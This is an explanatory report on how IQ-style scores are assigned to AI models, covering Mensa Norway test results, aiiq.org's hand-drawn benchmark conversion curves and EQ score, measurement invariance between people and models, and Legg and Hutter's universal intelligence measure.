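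Press reports of these scores need care because they copy a ranking that changes every week. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) gives 135 as the best score of 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147. Reports can also give quite different scores for the same model. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a chart of 5 June, puts Claude 4 Sonnet at 127, while a list that Mr Branding (2025) posted eight days later puts it at 118. The model was only a few weeks old, so its average was probably based on a few runs and could still change a lot. The score of o3 changed much less that spring, from 136 to 133.

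### The last six points

A person who gets all 35 items right scores 145, the same as someone who gets 33. TrackingAI gives scores of 148 and 151 only to AI models, by assuming that the last two items are worth three points each, like those before them. This assumption may be reasonable, but Mensa Norway publishes no human scores in this range that could confirm it. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 would score 145 or higher, and one in 3,000 would score 151 or higher, so much of the headline result depends on the last two items.

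Every item counts equally, so one wrong answer lowers a perfect score of 151 to 148. In practice, models miss the items at the end. NetEase reports that nearly every model solves the first ten items, while five solved item 35 and only two solved item 33. Those two were almost certainly the models that scored 151, since that score requires solving every item.

If 30 models all guessed at an item with six options, about five would be right, so luck alone could produce a count of five. The count of two on item 33 is lower, which suggests that many models choose the same wrong option. But luck can't explain the two perfect records, because the chance of guessing one such item correctly in seven separate runs is about one in 280,000. Both models either worked out the answer or already had it from their training data, and Lott wrote a second, unpublished test to tell which.

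Only two or three items on the public test now separate the best models. The difference between a score of 148 and 151 can come from one hard puzzle, while a three-point difference between lower scores might come from any one of a dozen puzzles.

### Words and pictures

Putting the puzzles into words greatly raised scores at first. GPT-4 went from no usable score to 85. In the list that Mr Branding posted in June 2025, o3 scored 133 with puzzles in words and 86 with pictures, a difference of about 16 items. Grok 3 Think scored 111 with words and 62 with pictures, and the lower score is no better than guessing.

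| Date | Model | IQ in words | IQ from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | o3 | 133 | 86 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | 135 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 150 | 145 |

Such a gap could have two causes. With a description, the model doesn't have to interpret an image, which is what Lott intended. It may also have less reasoning to do. Part of solving a matrix item is noticing which features matter, for example that the lines rotate while the dots only change in number. Whoever describes the item has to name its features, so a careful description can reveal part of the rule.

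In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California also gave models detailed text descriptions of the images to separate vision from reasoning. They judged GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, relatively good at reasoning but far from perfect, according to ISI's *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa*. The later Mensa scores suggest that vision was the larger problem. As vision improved, the gap shrank from 47 points to 12 and then to 5, and GPT-6 Astra solved all 35 items without any description. Nobody knows how much the wording of the descriptions raised the older text scores.

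The wording also affects the comparison with people, because Mensa Norway's norms come from people who saw pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues gave matrix puzzles to ten 2025 models as both pictures and text, and the models did better with text. People seem to do better with pictures, getting about 81% right, while groups of nine got only 43% or 44% right with rows of symbols. The two sets contained different puzzles, so this comparison is rough. Still, someone who had to solve the Mensa test from Lott's descriptions would probably score well below their usual IQ, so a text model's score of 133 compares it with people who took a version that is easier for humans.

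### Time, retries and settings

The 25-minute limit gives a person about 43 seconds per item. Some of the people whose scores set the norms must have run out of time before the hardest items, so their scores partly measure speed. No such limit applies to a model that can reason at length about each item separately, which matters because o1's gain came from reasoning before answering. With an hour or two, many people would presumably score higher too, and the same raw score would then convert to a lower IQ.

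More reasoning does not always help a model, however. When Haznitrama and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that allow this, accuracy on the multiple-choice text puzzles rose. They think long chains of reasoning led the models towards the wrong options. Scores also changed when models had to write the answer instead of choosing from eight options. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56% to 38.5%, while GPT-5 rose from 54% to 60.5%. A fall as large as Claude's would mean six fewer correct answers on the Mensa test, or 18 fewer IQ points.

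Retries matter less than they might seem to, as long as TrackingAI repeats a prompt only after a refusal, when a human examiner would also repeat the question. A refusal earns nothing, so a retry that produces a pure guess adds half an IQ point on average. If the model knows the answer, the retry recovers the three points it would have lost by refusing.

Reporting only the best of several runs would inflate a model's score, because models often change their answers. When Klein and Kovacs gave their vocabulary test three times, the chatbots gave different answers to 42% of the questions that came up more than once. Suppose a model always solves 25 of the Mensa items and has an even chance on each of the other ten. Its average IQ will be 136, but single runs will typically land about five points above or below that, and the best of seven runs will be around 142. Averaging seven runs cuts the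 typical error to about two points. CryptoSlate notes that TrackingAI publishes no margins of error, so readers can't see how much a given model's score varies between runs.

Models from late 2026 still answer inconsistently. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish report, covers a test, released by Google DeepMind on 24 November, of whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. The best models could solve nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 answered every repeat and variant correctly. Seven perfect runs on 35 difficult puzzles are unusually consistent by that standard.

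## How are benchmark results turned into an IQ?

The Mensa test contains one kind of puzzle, and the best models now solve every puzzle in it. The website aiiq.org uses a wider range of tasks, many of them much harder. Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor who co-founded the blockchain platform Stacks, created the site. It gives more than 50 language models an estimated IQ and places them on the bell curve of human scores. Shea converts their benchmark results to IQ points with curves that he set by hand.

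### From a percentage to an IQ

The first version used 12 benchmarks, which VentureBeat lists, in four groups that the site calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Benchmarks | Typical task | Share of the IQ per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another | 12.5% |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench | school competition problems, research-level problems, proofs | 6.25% |
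| Programmatic | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode | working at a command line, repairing real software, scientific programming | 8.3% |
| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond | expert questions, many of them in the sciences | 8.3% |

The calculation has three steps. A curve for each benchmark turns the model's score into an implied IQ. The implied IQs within a dimension are averaged, and then

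IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programmatic + academic).

For a model with a result on every benchmark, this order of averaging produces the shares in the table. Averaging by dimension keeps mathematics from dominating just because it has the most tests. It also makes ARC-AGI-1 count twice as much as AIME, because the abstract dimension has only two benchmarks. Equal weights are as much a choice as the 65% that Liu and Shi's scale gives to creating, though they look more neutral.

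The curves matter more than the weights. Suppose that on an invented benchmark, 20% correct corresponds to an IQ of 100, 60% to 130 and 100% to 150, with straight lines in between. A model that gets 40% right has an implied IQ of 115. If Shea had thought the benchmark a little harder and placed 130 at 50% correct, the same model would have an implied IQ of 120. Shea sets these points on aiiq.org by judging how hard the benchmark is, whereas on the Wechsler scales they are set from the results of a norm sample.

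As long as a benchmark's curve keeps rising, redrawing it doesn't change how models rank on that benchmark, but it can change how they rank on an average of several. For example, a model that scores 60% on each of two tests ties with one that scores 90% and 30% if both tests use the same straight line. If both use a curve that steepens towards the top, the model with uneven scores comes out ahead. If the curve flattens towards the top, the model with even scores does.

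### Lower ceilings and missing results

Full marks are weak evidence of high ability on benchmarks that are easy for current models or whose questions may have leaked into the training data. Shea therefore gives their implied IQs a lower ceiling than those of harder benchmarks. VentureBeat says the aim is to stop these benchmarks from inflating scores above 100.

This is sensible, but under plain averaging, a perfect result on a benchmark with a low ceiling can lower a strong model's score. Suppose a model has implied IQs of 140 on Humanity's Last Exam and 135 on CritPt, and full marks on GPQA Diamond, which in this example has a ceiling of 115. Its academic score is 130. If nobody had run GPQA Diamond on the model and the site skipped the missing result, the score would be 137.5, so developers would do better by not reporting a perfect result.

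The site therefore requires scores in at least two of the four dimensions before it gives a model an IQ, and its calculation deliberately lowers the score where a benchmark is missing. According to the site, "missing coverage cannot make a model look better by omission". Suppose a model scores 130 for abstract reasoning and 120 for programming, and has no scores in the other two dimensions. The average of the known scores is 125, but if the calculation fills each of the two gaps with 110, the IQ is 117.5.

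The rule removes much of the temptation to publish only flattering results. But when few people have tested a model, as with those from small developers, a low IQ may reflect thin testing as well as weak performance. Such a model's IQ can also rise when new results come in, although the model hasn't changed. And leaving out a result lowers a model's IQ only if the filled-in value is lower than the score the model would have got. In the example, a model that would have scored 90 in mathematics gains five points from having no mathematics result.

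### The same model with a new score

Within weeks of the launch, Shea changed the method from 12 benchmarks in four dimensions to 18 in five, so each dimension now counts for a fifth of the IQ instead of a quarter. This can change a model's IQ even if its abilities stay the same. For example, a model with scores of 140, 140, 130 and 120 in the first four dimensions would have an IQ of 132.5 under the first version. If it scored 110 in the fifth dimension, its IQ would drop to 128.

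A rival with 130 in every dimension would have trailed it by 2.5 points before the new dimension was added and would now lead it by two. If the first four scores stay the same, a model with a four-point lead falls behind when it scores more than 16 points below its rival in the new dimension. The top two models on the site were roughly four points apart in May.

Something similar happened in 2026 to the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a better-known composite score that does not use the IQ scale. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first with 64.9. In October the firm added two new benchmarks, upgraded three, removed three others and set new weights. The highest score was then only 58, for Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 57, although AI had not got worse. Artificial Analysis reports that the new version also increased the best model's lead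 over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) from 3 points to 12, so the change affected the gaps between models as well as the general level of the scores.

At the same time, the firm launched a separate Progress Index to track models over the years on one continuous scale. The site aiiq.org uses a single number for both purposes, so an IQ from it needs a date and version beside it, much as a Wechsler score needs the edition of the test.

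### The scores of May 2026

VentureBeat read these approximate figures off the site's charts in mid-May, under the first version.

| Model | Estimated IQ |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 136 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 131 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 129 |
| leading Chinese models, such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 112 to 118 |
| GPT-4-turbo (October 2023) | 75 |

The site's chart shows a rise of about 60 points in 30 months, or two points a month. Models certainly improved enormously over that time, but the figure of 60 is much less certain, because the number of points a model gains for a better benchmark score depends on how steeply Shea drew the curves. The rule for missing results may also have inflated the figure. Several of the benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam, appeared long after GPT-4-turbo. Either somebody tested the old model on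 them later, or the calculation filled the gaps with low values, which would make the starting point too low and the rise too steep.

All the models in the table are now well behind the best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's score as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest of the site's mathematics benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 27% on the second version of the same test. A model that scores 98% has an implied IQ close to the ceiling Shea chose. The highest IQ that aiiq.org can give is an average of such ceilings, so the site has a top score, as the Mensa test does, but there is less explanation for where that score is set.

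Critics anticipated this when the site launched. One replied to its scores on X with "ARC AGI 3 disagrees", referring to the successor of the two abstract benchmarks. Within months, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on that benchmark too. The site acknowledges in its documentation that "benchmarks become stale" and calls its method a living document. Frequent revision is probably the only way to keep such a scale useful for the highest-scoring models, but each revision makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

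### Two IQs for one model

One commentator asked why Shea did not give the models an official Mensa-type test. TrackingAI already did that, and its scores differed from his. That spring, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 on the Mensa Norway test and about 131 on aiiq.org. On the human bell curve, about one person in 320 scores above 141 and one in 50 above 131.

The gap can be far wider for older models. On the Wechsler scale, GPT-4 Turbo scored 136 for verbal comprehension and 50 for perceptual reasoning, while aiiq.org gives the model an IQ of 75.

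The scores differ partly because the scales cover different abilities, which can also make a person's results differ between two IQ tests. But publishers calibrate both human tests with norm samples, so 15 points on either test is one standard deviation among people. A person who scores 141 on one and 131 on the other ranked higher relative to the first test's norm sample than to the second's, give or take measurement error.

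A point on one AI scale may differ in size from a point on the other, and there is no known way to convert between them. Near the top of the Mensa test, ten points are a little over three puzzles. On aiiq.org, ten points span part of several hand-drawn curves and don't correspond to any known difference between people. So we can't conclude from the gap between 141 and 131 that Gemini is better at puzzles than at the rest. It might be, or Shea might have drawn his curves ten points lower than a norm sample would have put them.

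Rankings are safer to compare than scores, since they don't depend on the size of a point. Both scales showed a tight group at the top that spring. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026*, which uses TrackingAI's scores, puts Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the picture-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro joint first at 145. VentureBeat names five models in aiiq.org's leading group, none of them a Grok model. The two lists don't cover all the same versions, so this is only weak evidence that the scales put different models at the top.

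TrackingAI alone produces more than one IQ per model, because it runs both a public test and one whose questions it keeps private. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on the private test in July 2026, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), and 145 on the public test in September. A headline that gives a model's IQ without naming the test could be off by about ten points for this reason alone.

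Other indices use numbers that look like IQs but are not. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* gives the model 156 on the research group's capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the group estimates each benchmark's difficulty statistically from the results of many models. Shea sets it by hand. Epoch AI does not call the 156 an IQ, but a reader who sees it next to IQs of 131 and 141 could easily mistake it for one.

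### The EQ score

The site also gives each model an "EQ", for emotional intelligence, based on EQ-Bench 3, which tests models in role-play and conversation, and Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Both use Elo ratings, a method from chess for estimating players' strength from their wins and losses. The site converts each rating to EQ points using a scale made of straight-line segments, then averages the two.

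EQ-Bench 3 uses Anthropic's Claude as its judge, and the site acknowledges that this could favour Anthropic's models. The site first subtracted 200 Elo points from each Anthropic model's score on that benchmark and later raised the deduction to 300. It makes no deduction from the Arena ratings, because those come from human votes.

On the usual Elo scale, a 200-point deduction treats an Anthropic model and a rival as equals when Claude prefers the Anthropic model in about 76% of comparisons. A 300-point deduction raises that to about 85%. If 100 Elo points were worth five EQ points, increasing the deduction from 200 to 300 would lower every Anthropic model's final EQ by another 2.5 points.

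Few rankings correct for their own judge, and an imperfect correction is better than none. But the deduction grew by half within weeks, so it looks like an estimate based on little data. AI IQ could have another model judge the same conversations and measure how far the ratings of Anthropic's models drop. A flat deduction also assumes that Claude favours every Anthropic model equally, old or new. Even with the 200 points taken off, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest EQ in May, at about 132.

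The name "EQ" is also too strong for what goes into the score. Half of it comes from Arena, where people vote for the answer they like better. They may like it because it is correct or well laid out, so this half is closer to a measure of general popularity than of emotional intelligence.

### The case for one number, and the objections

The best argument for aiiq.org is that comparing models without it is hard. At least 14 major companies offer models, and each chooses which benchmarks to report, often those that make its models look good. A buyer who wants to compare ten models has to work through tables that don't match. Thibaut Mélen, a technology commentator, found the site "much easier to understand" than another giant leaderboard, and a business strategist wrote that the scores fitted his own experience.

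VentureBeat thinks the site's most useful chart is the one that plots IQ against cost. The site takes the price of a task with 2 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) and adjusts it for how many tokens each model tends to use. GPT-5.5 cost more than $30 a task and Claude Opus 4.7 more than $50. GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 had IQs between 112 and 120 and cost roughly $1 to $5. VentureBeat concludes that companies should send hard problems to expensive models and the rest to cheap ones. That is reasonable advice, but the chart doesn't show which problems are hard enough to need an expensive model, because nobody knows what a model with an IQ of 136 can do that one with an IQ of 115 can't.

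Many critics object that AI abilities are too uneven to sum up in one number. One pointed out that GPT-5.5, the highest scorer on the site, failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces. None of the 12 benchmarks involves telling the time, so that weakness could not lower its IQ. The four dimension scores show some of the unevenness, and a buyer would learn more from them than from their average.

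A more basic objection is that Shea set the curves without testing people. For some of the benchmarks, it is hard to see how testing people would help. Most adults would get nothing right on FrontierMath or CritPt, so most of a norm sample would score zero, and the results wouldn't show what score corresponds to an IQ of 120. The site's reply is that the IQ scale offers "an intuitive frame of reference, not a claim of equivalence". That answers the charge that Shea measured human IQ badly, but it doesn't fit well with the site's main chart, which places the models on the human bell curve, where a position only shows what share of people score higher or lower.

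Other users complained that the method was opaque. This is partly unfair, since the site names its benchmarks and shows the shape of every curve. But VentureBeat notes that the site has not published its raw data or exact formulas. Outsiders therefore can't redraw the curves within reasonable limits to see whether GPT-5.5 still comes first, or check how much of a four-point lead comes from the models and how much from the way the curves were drawn.

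## What does an average of 100 mean for a machine?

On a human IQ test, 100 is the average score of a norm sample made up only of people. A model's IQ on such a test shows where its raw score would fall among people. An IQ of 100 means that the model got as many items right as an average person, but it does not show how the model compares with an average model.

### From a score to "one person in 3,000"

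Press reports often translate an AI IQ into rarity, by looking up how much of the bell curve lies above the score.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.0 | about 1 in 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | about 1 in 120 |
| 145 | 3.0 | about 1 in 740 |
| 151 | 3.4 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | about 1 in 8 billion |

Versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on TrackingAI's private test in July 2026, and the headline of 凤凰网科技's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) called the model smarter than 99% of people. NetEase gave a score of 151 a rarity of one person in 3,000, or about 2.7 million people worldwide. The web page *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* gives leading models of 2025 an IQ of at least 195, with a rarity of "1 in 10B". The bell curve predicts about one person on Earth at that level, so nobody could check the figure against real people. The page warns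 that such comparisons are not straightforward.

The figures for 136 and 151 support only the claim that few people would get this many items right. Even that claim needs some caution for 151, because it depends on TrackingAI's extension of the Mensa Norway scale. The headlines go much further, claiming that the model has the general ability of the rare people who score this high.

Among people, a high score on one kind of puzzle is evidence of other abilities because the abilities are correlated, but the evidence is weaker than the rarity figures suggest. If scores on matrix items and vocabulary correlate at 0.6, people who are 2.4 standard deviations above average on matrix items will average 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 standard deviations above average on vocabulary. That is an IQ of about 122, which about one person in 13 exceeds. For a model, even this weaker inference fails because the 0.6 describes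 how people differ from one another, and GPT-4o's uneven Wechsler scores show how wrong the inference can be.

### The same total from different items

Psychologists would ask whether the test measures the same thing in the same way in people and models, a property called measurement invariance. In this invented test, a person and a model each answer four of the six items correctly.

| Item | People who solve it | Person | Model |
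|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | right |
| 2 | 90% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 75% | right | wrong |
| 4 | 50% | right | right |
| 5 | 25% | wrong | right |
| 6 | 10% | wrong | right |

The person's total suggests that they can solve items up to medium difficulty and would probably solve another one like item 2. The same prediction would be wrong for the model, because item 6 is hard for people but easy for this model, and item 2 is the reverse. The tie depended on which items were in the test. If the examiner replaced items 5 and 6 with two more like items 2 and 3, the person would score six and the model two.

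Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a formal definition of invariance from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability behind them, g for the group and F for the probability distribution. Once we know a taker's ability, learning that the taker is a machine should not change the chances of any answer. In the simplest model, the score on item i is

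Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where αᵢ reflects how easy the item is, λᵢ is its loading on the ability and εᵢ is noise. If only the loadings match between two groups, the items depend on the ability equally strongly in both. To compare totals fairly, the values of αᵢ have to match as well, and in the invented test they clearly don't.

### What the statistical checks have found

The simplest check is to see whether the same questions are hard for models and people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated how hard benchmark questions were based on which models solved them, then compared these estimates with human measures such as expert ratings. The correlations were weakly positive on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam across many subjects. Expert ratings are only a substitute for people's actual results, since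 experts can misjudge what people find hard.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use models as stand-ins for students when trying out new questions. Models can partly reproduce how people rank questions by difficulty while getting the level of difficulty badly wrong. In one example, the typical error was 1.9 units on a scale where the questions' difficulty ranged only from −2 to 2. Models are also not good at predicting what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty, and the models' estimates matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results.

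The comparison may work better for the Mensa test. Models mostly fail on the late, hard items, which is a rough sign that the order of difficulty of matrix items is partly the same for people and models.

A more exact check looks for differential item functioning, which means that takers with the same overall ability have different chances on an item depending on their group. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, ran it on a chemistry test of 22 questions that 931 high school students had taken. They gave the same test 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each question they fitted

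log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁R + b₂G + b₃RG,

where R is the taker's score on all the other questions and G is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a student. If b₂ is not zero, the question favours one group among takers of equal ability. If b₃ is not zero, the size of that advantage changes with ability.

Students and chatbots had similar totals, at about 15.7 and 16.8 right answers, but their results on individual questions differed. On question 17, about whether mass is conserved over a whole experiment, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs were right. On question 22, 66% of students and 24% of chatbot runs were right. Across all 22 questions, the two sets of percentages have a correlation of about −0.07, so knowing which questions students often got wrong would not help predict which ones chatbots often got wrong.

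The method flagged ten questions. Zeinfeld and colleagues then repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots, to see how often it flagged questions wrongly. Question 5 proved unreliable, which left nine. On the four that favoured chatbots, students averaged 46% and chatbots 89%. On the five that favoured students, students averaged 83% and chatbots 44%. An examiner could therefore make either group look far better by choosing questions from the same test. Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots did well on questions where fixed rules apply and students often hold a misconception, and badly on those with incomplete diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations.

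These results pool old and new chatbots, whose scores formed two separate peaks, so some of the weaknesses may be found mainly in the older ones. But invariance can also fail within a set of models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared benchmark questions in English with the same questions in other languages. About 48% of the questions on a mathematics benchmark and 32% on a general knowledge benchmark showed differential item functioning. For the general knowledge questions in Swahili, the share was 69%.

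The last check compares factor structure, meaning which items go together and how strongly they load on the underlying trait. Sühr and colleagues examined a personality item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%. They had to leave out 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

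Other questionnaires have given mixed results. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found no sensible structure in the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a personality questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models and found that answers about work performance had the same structure as people's answers in all 30 models for which the analysis reached a solution. On all four of its questionnaires, though, a single general factor explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's.

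Questionnaires have no right answers, so this is only indirect evidence about IQ tests. A direct check of invariance would need many different models to take a full battery such as the Wechsler scale, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' study included ten. A strong general factor across benchmarks, like the one Haznitrama and colleagues found in 156 models, would not establish invariance, which requires the loadings for models to match those for people on the same tests.

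All three checks also depend on wrong answers. A model that gets 35 out of 35 on the Mensa test makes no errors to compare with people's, so the scores behind the most striking claims of rarity are the hardest to check.

### The case against human tests

Researchers were arguing about this well before chatbots. In 2011, after IBM's program Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that the journal *Intelligence* devise a set of IQ tests for it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that a far simpler program had already scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. The program, an undergraduate project from 2003, had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It could continue number series and fill in missing letters, but its score on most other kinds of question was calculated by assuming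 random guesses, so it plainly didn't have the general ability of an average person.

Detterman's journal could have responded with items that the program would fail. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots. Such a test separates people from current machines, but that doesn't make it a good test of intelligence, and it needs replacing whenever machines improve.

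Choosing the items that depend most on g in people would not work either, because a g loading calculated from people's scores is a poor guide to what a machine's success means. The 2003 program was good at series completion, which depends heavily on g, but machines of the time could not read distorted letters, a task that probably depends on g very little.

The example of the 2003 program is less convincing now. That program was written for a few question formats, while developers quoted by ETtoday describe GPT-5.6 building working applications from a single prompt. It is much more reasonable to think that GPT-5.6 has broad abilities, but the evidence for that comes from the applications, and the score of 136 adds little to it.

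Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider IQ tests a very good instrument for people, and a better idea for machines than chess or quiz shows. Sühr and colleagues are more critical. They compare giving an IQ test to a language model to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but if it showed zero, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. They object that publishers calibrated the test on a different population, and that the trait it measures may not exist in a model in its human form. If it doesn't, recalibrating the test would not help.

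They also warn that human test results can falsely suggest that an AI system is competent. They argue that reports of GPT-4 passing the bar exam encouraged misplaced trust, and point to three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing AI-invented cases in a filing. The danger is real, but this example is weak evidence that the reports contributed to it, since the lawyers might have trusted the chatbot without hearing about the exam.

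"Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests" makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. It accepts that comparing models with people on human tests can give valuable insights into what models can do, but rejects treating the result as a measurement of a human trait without first checking that the test works the same way in models.

### A norm sample of machines

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous" because there is no standard population of machines to compare against. If a test were given to many models and their average set at 100, the scores would depend on which models were chosen. Even the difficulty of an item would depend on the sample, because a programmer can build a machine that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones.

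Language models are a narrower group than all possible machines, but someone would still have to decide what counts as one model. Suppose five models get 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 items right. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so the model with 25 has an IQ of about 111. If the developer of the best model then releases it in three more sizes, each of which also gets 30, the mean rises to 23.75. The IQ of the model with 25 drops to about 103, although the model hasn't changed.

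Real rankings contain this kind of duplication. In ETtoday's report, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and a version that reads pictures are listed separately, each with a score of 136. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a small number of originals. The same model can also score differently depending on how long it is set to reason. A norm sample could have one entry per developer, per model or per setting, and 100 would represent a different level of performance in each case. The WAIS-5 sample of people follows the US census, but there is no equivalent census of models.

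Millions of people can use the same model at once, but those copies don't differ from one another as people do. A norm sample made of copies would have almost no spread for a standard deviation to measure. Zeinfeld and colleagues treated each of the 20 runs per chatbot as an "artificial student", which gave them 120 sets of answers from only six models. The differences between runs of one model show how consistently it answers rather than how ability varies in a population. Variation also matters because, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out, correlations between tests appear only when the scores vary enough.

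The average would also move with every release. The best score on the Mensa test rose by 30 points in two years, about as much as the Flynn effect raised human scores in a century. On a scale that always set the current average model at 100, o1 would have fallen from near the top to well below average between 2024 and 2026. A publisher could avoid this by fixing 100 at the average for a stated date, as a price index has a base year. But the scale would then lose the main attraction of IQ, because few readers would know how capable the average model was on that date.

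### Where a comparison with people is useful

Despite the case against them, human tests make sense when a machine might replace a person on a task. The people who now do that task are the natural standard, whether or not the machine works in the same way. An employer choosing between a model and a translator, for example, needs to know whose translations contain fewer mistakes. The employer can compare them without assuming invariance, as long as the conclusion is only about the task in the test.

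Schools and employers that allow AI in their tests need the same kind of comparison. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that they should first find out how often the AI alone gets each item right. If it gets an item right 80% of the time, a candidate who copies its answers will also score about 80%, and only the remaining 20% can show what a better candidate adds. The institute behind the paper is developing a commercial test along these lines, so it has an interest in the argument, but the reasoning is sound. This method requires results for each item, because a total score wouldn't show which ones the AI can do.

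The reply is weaker for IQ tests, because hardly anyone is paid to solve matrix items. Employers give applicants these tests because the scores predict how people perform on other tasks, but evidence that they predict anything similar for models is missing. Norms based on the work itself would be more useful. If a model answers more tax questions correctly than 90% of a sample of accountants, a firm can look at the questions, check who the accountants were and decide whether its own work is similar enough.

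## Can a machine be scored without a human norm?

A score that sets 100 at the average depends on which people or models took the test. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid this by taking both the tasks and their weights from mathematics. Liu and Shi's scale also uses no norm sample, but a panel of experts chose its weights.

The best-known attempt to score machines without a human norm is a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

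### Every environment, with most weight on the simple ones

In their framework, an agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads a toss will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "one" wins half the time, and "none" and "two" each win a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

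The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about one in a million.

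Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so some have to count for more. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The number series shows that test writers expect people to prefer simple rules, but it is weaker support for giving simple environments nearly all the weight.

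The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores badly. Deep Blue, IBM's superb chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, and a learner that also plans ahead does better still. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank, but they suggest that people might not score far above some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

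Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no method can always tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition for practical tests to approximate.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoided calculating complexity by generating programs at random and using each one as an environment. Every additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs come up more often and the weights take care of themselves. The score is a plain average,

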